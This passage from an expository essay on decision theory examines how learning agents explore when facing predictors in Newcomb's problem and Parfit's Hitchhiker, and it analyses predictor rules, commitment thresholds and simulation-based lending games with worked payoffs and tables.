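According to the essay, Troll Bridge is unfair and doesn't count against exploration. Randomized trials are one of the main ways to find out what causes what, and the troll sabotages them. Someone could design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. The essay at first makes an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis about the world at random and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this method randomizes too, and the reply conceded that a troll could target it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

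That defence only partly applies to zero tolerance. An agent can't fairly be blamed for failing to learn from trials that the predictor spoils. But a predictor may have its own reasons for refusing to deal with agents that randomize, and then the agent loses the million whether or not the test was fair.

### Exploring over policies

If the trouble is that exploration is unpredictable, the agent could explore in a way the predictor can foresee. *Predictable Exploration*, another forum essay, develops this idea. In Newcomb's problem, the learner could choose its plan for the round at random before the predictor reads it. The plan would usually be to take one box for certain, and occasionally to take both for certain. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 under all of the rules, and the learner soon prefers one box. The hitchhiker would likewise compare $999,000 for a plan to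 pay with nothing for a plan to refuse, provided that it attributes its nights in the desert to the plan and not to an action in town.

The result depends on when the draw happens. If the predictor instead reads the whole program before the plan is drawn, it sees an agent that takes both boxes with some small probability, and the learner is back to ordinary exploration. A predictor that follows Nozick's 1974 wording might also leave the box empty because the choice still results from a random event.

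According to the essay, exploring predictably has two problems. The first concerns agents that reason about their own behaviour, specifically logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what they will do. If such an agent can foresee its own exploration, it knows which action it is about to take, and nothing guarantees that its estimates for the other actions are accurate. The essay tentatively proposes letting an earlier stage of the agent's reasoning choose the policy. That stage can't foresee the exploration, but a predictor that thinks for longer can. The essay leaves open how early is too early to choose sensibly.

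The second problem is that other players can exploit an agent whose actions they foresee. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that explores by predictably cooperating will find that its opponent defects, so it learns to defect too. The essay therefore proposes exploring over policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent that foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that following it is beneficial. The essay concedes that some opponents would defect anyway, and that a shrewd one might hold out for an even more generous policy.

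In a later comment, the essay's author explained that exploring predictably over actions helps an agent learn which single action to settle on, but doesn't help an agent that ought to randomize. Under the most-likely-action rule, for example, an agent that tests only p = 1 and p = 0 will settle on p = 1. If it also tests p = 0.51, it will find that this pays $490 more. Under the proportional and zero-tolerance rules, it would find that p = 0.51 is far worse than p = 1.

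Some differences between policies are too small to learn in practice. Against a predictor that runs three simulations, the best policy beats always one-boxing by eight cents a round, but its winnings typically vary by nearly $300. An agent would need about 12 million rounds for the error in its average winnings to shrink to the size of the gain.

Bell and colleagues also suggest having a program learn to estimate reward as a function of the whole policy. In principle this avoids the failures they describe, but they say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

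A predictor that responds to probabilities is harder to discover than one that responds to actions. When the predictor responds to the action, the box is full if the agent takes one box and empty otherwise, and even an agent with a fixed policy can see the pattern. When the predictor responds to p, the agent's probability of taking one box, an agent that always keeps p at 0.99 can't tell the predictor from a machine that ignores p. Its observations are the same as if the box were filled every time, under the most-likely-action rule, or by a lottery 99% of the time, under the proportional rule. To detect the difference, the agent has to vary p and record both p and its action in each round.

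### An agent that already knows the rule

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that chooses among policies in a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box, if it is full, and $1 in the clear one. The agent is infra-Bayesian, which means that it can consider a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and picks the policy with the best worst case. If the predictor's accuracy is R, it predicts one-boxing with probability

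p(2R − 1) + (1 − R).

This is the proportional rule with an unreliable predictor. The agent's expected payoff is

10[p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff by 20R − 11. The change is zero at R = 0.55, where every p has an expected payoff of $5.50. Above that accuracy, the best policy is always to take one box, and below it, always to take both. At the usual stakes, the threshold is 0.5005. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward.

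Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all of the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't discover any of this by exploring. They state that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned." The agent had only one possible environment to consider, so the worst case was also the expected case, and an ordinary agent that compared the expected payoffs of policies would have made the same choices. The experiment shows that comparing policies leads to one-boxing once the agent knows how the predictor responds, but an agent that wasn't given the formula for that response would still have to learn it.

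### When low regret means low reward

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned. In Newcomb's problem this measure can favour the wrong policy. If the predictor responds to p, an agent that always takes one box has a regret of $1,000 in every round, because it could also have taken the clear box. An agent that always takes both boxes has no regret, although it earns at most $1,000 per round.

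Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give an example with rewards between 0 and 1. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing is worth p/4 more than that. The agent misses out on the extra p/4 whenever it takes one box, which happens with probability p, so its expected regret is p²/4. Its expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

| p | Expected reward | Expected regret |
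|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both columns rise with p. An agent that minimized regret would always take both boxes and earn a third of what it could have. In a second example, the two actions are always worth the same amount, 1/4 + p/2. Regret is zero for every policy, so minimizing regret gives the agent no reason to prefer p = 1, which is clearly the best.

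Oesterheld and colleagues therefore reject low regret as a requirement of rationality. They propose an agent that tests hypotheses, each of which specifies an action and predicts its reward. The agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects to get, and can reject one only if its rewards in those tests have fallen short of its predictions. The hypothesis that one-boxing earns a million dollars will pass every test if the box is full whenever the agent takes one box. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to one-box.

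That condition holds under outcome prediction, where the predictor foresees the tests too. It can fail when the predictor responds to p. If the agent usually takes both boxes and tests one-boxing at random, a predictor that goes by the most likely action leaves the box empty for every test, so the hypothesis that one-boxing earns a million fails each time.

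## Which rule would a predictor adopt for its own purposes?

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify the predictor's motive, but the predictor's excellent record suggests that it wants to be right. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker wants to be paid. These aims favour different rules, and the best rule for each aim changes if the predictor can announce its rule before agents choose p, their probability of cooperating.

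### A predictor that wants to be right

For any p, a predictor is right most often if it always predicts the agent's most likely action. When p is above one half, its accuracy is p, compared with p² + (1 − p)² under the proportional rule. The difference, (2p − 1)(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.75. Against an agent that rarely explores, a predictor following the proportional rule makes about twice as many mistakes as one that always predicts the most likely action, because its own random device picks the less likely action about as often as the agent's does.

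A zero-tolerance predictor is always right if "will randomize" counts as a prediction. In the last column of the table, being right means matching the agent's action instead, so the predictor is right about a randomizing agent only when that agent takes both boxes.

| p | Most likely action | Proportional | Zero tolerance, judged by the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
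| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.02% | 1% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A predictor's good overall record may be of little use to an individual. In Neal's example, two equal groups take one box with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the predictor goes by each person's most likely action. People who take one box average $800,000 and those who take both average $201,000, the same as with an ordinary predictor that is 80% accurate. But people who know their own group also know what is in the box, and within each group taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more, even though an outsider might conclude from the overall averages that one-boxing pays.

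This predictor would meet a weaker requirement that Neal considers, which is that nothing a participant knows, including their own p, should change the probability that the prediction is correct. The example meets it only because 0.8 and 0.2 are equally far from one half. If the second group took one box with probability 0.4, the predictor would predict 80% of the first group correctly and 60% of the second, so people who knew their group would know how likely their prediction was to be correct. Under the proportional rule, the predictor would be correct for only 68% of people in the original groups, but nobody could deduce what was in the box.

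The ranking so far takes p as given, but it can reverse if agents know the rule before they fix p. Agents facing the most-likely-action rule gain by moving p toward one half, which lowers the predictor's accuracy toward 50%. Under the proportional rule, they do best at p = 1, where the predictor is always right. A predictor that wants to be right about agents who know its rule should therefore not predict their most likely action, even though doing so is the most accurate response to any particular p.

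None of this gives the predictor a reason to prefer one-boxers. It would be just as accurate if everyone took both boxes, and it would save a million dollars each time.

### A driver who wants to be paid

The driver does have a reason to prefer hitchhikers who pay. Let d now stand for what the trip costs the driver, in fuel and time, and let c be the payment, as before. A hitchhiker who pays with probability p is worth pc − d to the driver, so a driver who knows p breaks even when

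p = d/c.

If the trip costs $200 and the payment is $1,000, the driver breaks even when the hitchhiker is 20% likely to pay, because one payment covers five trips. The driver should therefore pick up a hitchhiker who is 30% likely to pay, even though that hitchhiker will probably refuse. If the trip costs $900, the threshold rises to 90%. The most-likely-action rule always sets the threshold at 50%, so it suits only a driver whose trip costs half the payment.

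A hitchhiker who knows the driver's threshold does best by paying with exactly that probability. If the threshold is 20%, four out of five hitchhikers refuse to pay once they reach town. The driver's average profit is then zero, even though the driver correctly judges each hitchhiker's probability of paying and never offers a ride at an expected loss.

### Announcing a stricter threshold

The driver can do better by committing to a stricter threshold before hitchhikers choose p. The calculation below uses only the payoffs already given and is not from the literature.

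Suppose the driver commits to a threshold t above d/c. A hitchhiker whose life is at stake will meet it and choose p = t, so the driver expects tc − d. With a $1,000 payment, each percentage point added to the threshold is worth $10 a ride. If hitchhikers can make themselves perfectly reliable, the best threshold is 1, which earns the driver the full $800. (When the ride is worth less than the payment, the driver can't go that far. Someone who values the ride at $800 will accept a threshold of at most 0.8.)

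Now suppose that even hitchhikers who fully intend to pay fail at a rate η, because they have lost their card or the cash machine is broken. The highest possible p is then 1 − η. In the table, η = 1% and the trip costs $200.

| Announced threshold | What hitchhikers do | Driver's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Pay 20% of the time | $0 |
| 0.5 | Pay 50% of the time | $300 |
| 0.9 | Pay 90% of the time | $700 |
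| 0.99 | Pay 99% of the time | $790 |
| 0.995 | Cannot qualify | $0 |
| 1 | Cannot qualify | $0 |

The best threshold is 1 − η, provided that (1 − η)c is more than d. A driver who requires certainty of payment gives no rides and so collects no payments.

Setting the threshold a point too low costs the driver $10 a ride, while setting it slightly too high costs $790, so a driver who is unsure of η should err on the low side. If error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the best threshold is 98%, with an expected profit of $780. At a threshold of 99%, the driver would turn away half the hitchhikers, and the expected profit would fall to $395.

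A driver could also announce the proportional rule. Hitchhikers would then make themselves as reliable as they can, and at η = 1% the driver would expect 0.99 × $790, or $782.10. That is $7.90 less than with the ideal threshold, but the proportional rule doesn't require the driver to know η.

A much gentler rule earns the driver even more. Suppose the driver rescues each hitchhiker with probability 1 − s(1 − p), where s is 0.2%. A hitchhiker who lowered p from 0.99 to 0.5 would save $490 on average, but would raise the chance of being left in the desert by about 0.1 percentage points, at an expected cost of about $979. Because the hitchhiker's life is worth a thousand payments, any s above roughly 0.1% makes it worthwhile to pay reliably. At p = 0.99, the driver leaves behind one person in 50,000 and expects to earn $789.98.

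### Would the driver stick to it?

All these announcements require the driver to turn down profitable rides. A driver who has announced a threshold of 0.99 and meets a hitchhiker with p = 0.5 would make $300 on average by giving the ride anyway. If hitchhikers expect the driver to give in, they will ignore the announcement, and the effective threshold falls back to 0.2. A driver who makes this trip every week may have a reputation to protect, but one who passes through the desert once has little reason to refuse the $300.

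Who commits first also matters, because von Stengel and Zamir's result about the advantage of committing applies to whichever side does so first. A hitchhiker who irrevocably settled on p = 0.5 before hearing the announcement can't respond to it, so the predictor gains only a reputation with others by enforcing the threshold against that person.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out such threats by assuming that a player who has learned what another will do always makes the most profitable response. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply, and suggest dropping the assumption in future work.

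### When reading the agent costs money

The driver's zero profit becomes a serious problem if reading a hitchhiker costs anything. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a lending game that shows why. In it, Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probabilities that Bob's robot will follow. Here are the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. The middle row comes from an extended version of the game.

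| | Robot cooperates | Robot steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lends on full terms | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice lends on safer terms | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the safer terms, Alice is in the position of a driver who spends $100,000 on a trip for a possible $120,000 payment, so her break-even threshold is 100/120, or 83.3%.

Suppose Bob is about to submit a robot that always cooperates. If he replaces it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice still expects to gain $18,800 by lending, so the change won't make her refuse, and Bob's expected gain rises from $20,000 to $20,800. Each further percentage-point drop in the cooperation rate lowers Alice's expected gain by $1,200 and raises Bob's by $800.

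Alice has already spent the $2,000 on the simulation by the time she sees the result, so Bob can go as low as 83.3%. Her gain from lending covers the price of the simulation only at 102/120, or 85%, and above, so she has no reason to buy it and doesn't make the loan.

Alice could save the deal if she could bind herself to run the simulation every time and to lend only to robots that cooperate at least 99% of the time. Bob would then comply. Alice would expect $16,800 after paying for the simulation, and Bob would expect $20,800.

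Kovařík and colleagues prove that the failure is general. Take any game in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Suppose the first player can pay to learn the second player's probabilities in advance. The theorem says that this option never creates an equilibrium in which both players do better than they could without it. (It assumes that the second player never picks a response when some other response would be better for both.)

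The proof depends on the second player being able to respond differently to each move. Bob can program his robot to respond as harshly as possible to every move except one, and to respond to that one by leaving Alice only what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. The simulation then shows her which move to make, but the move doesn't gain her enough to justify running the simulation.

The theorem covers the hitchhiker, who decides whether to pay only after seeing that the driver has provided the ride. Yudkowsky's driver reads faces for free and so can at least break even. If reading a face cost a dollar, a driver who couldn't commit to a stricter threshold would lose that dollar on every hitchhiker who had lowered p to d/c, and would do better to drive on.

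### How partial trust helps

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. In the extended game, she can secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks. Both players then earn less if the robot cooperates, but the robot can steal only $25,000.

If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice expects 20p − 100(1 − p) from the full terms and 10p − 25(1 − p) from the safer ones, in thousands of dollars. These are equal when

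10p = 75(1 − p),

so p = 75/85, or 88.2%. Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3% and give the formula (100 − 25)/(20 − 10), which equals 7.5. That number is the odds of cooperation to theft at the threshold, and odds of 7.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 88.2%.

Below this threshold Alice switches to the safer terms, which earn Bob less, so he stops lowering his rate at 88.2%. At that rate Alice expects $5,882 from lending on either set of terms, which makes the simulation affordable.

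Alice would still like to save the $2,000 that a simulation costs, so in equilibrium she simulates only about 31% of the time and otherwise lends on the safer terms. Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always steals the other 8%. When Alice simulates, she lends on the full terms if she finds the 88.2% robot and refuses to lend if she finds the one that always steals. On average Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, compared with nothing for either of them in the original game. If a simulation cost half as much, Bob would submit the stealing robot half as often.

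The safer terms work only if three conditions hold. They must offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than the full terms do, so lending half the money wouldn't help. Bob must gain enough from the full terms to make reliability worth his while. And the robot must be unable to tell which terms it has been given, because otherwise Bob would have it steal whenever Alice chose the safer ones, and they would no longer be a real alternative.

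It is hard to think of a counterpart in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver would need a second kind of ride, on which the driver loses less if the hitchhiker refuses to pay. Hitchhikers would have to like this ride less than the ordinary one, but be unable to tell which they had been given, even after reaching town.

### Foreseeing the payment itself

A driver who can pay to foresee whether the hitchhiker will actually pay, not just the probability, is in a stronger position. Kovařík and colleagues found in the 2023 model that when a small change in the price of a prediction alters the equilibrium, it typically changes how often the other player cheats but not how often the predictor checks.

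Applied to the hitchhiker, their reasoning gives a surprisingly low rate of checking. Suppose it costs the driver $20 to foresee whether a hitchhiker will pay, and the trip again costs $200. Refusing saves the hitchhiker $1,000 but forfeits a $1,000,000 rescue if the driver has checked, so hitchhikers are indifferent between paying and refusing when the driver checks one in a thousand. The driver, in turn, is indifferent about checking when 10% of hitchhikers refuse, since a $20 check then saves a $200 trip one time in ten. The driver expects $700 a ride, and the hitchhiker expects $999,000. If a check cost only $10, refusals would fall to 5%, but the driver would still check one hitchhiker in a thousand. (There is also an equilibrium in which almost everyone refuses and the driver never stops.)

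But more foresight can also leave the predictor worse off. Suppose Bob must keep his share of the profits from cooperating with Alice in a password-protected account. If Alice could foresee everything his robot will do, she could foresee the password and empty the account, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she could learn only the robot's probabilities, a randomly generated password would be safe. Kovařík and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that in some games both players benefit when the predictor can learn probabilities, but not when it can foresee the draw.
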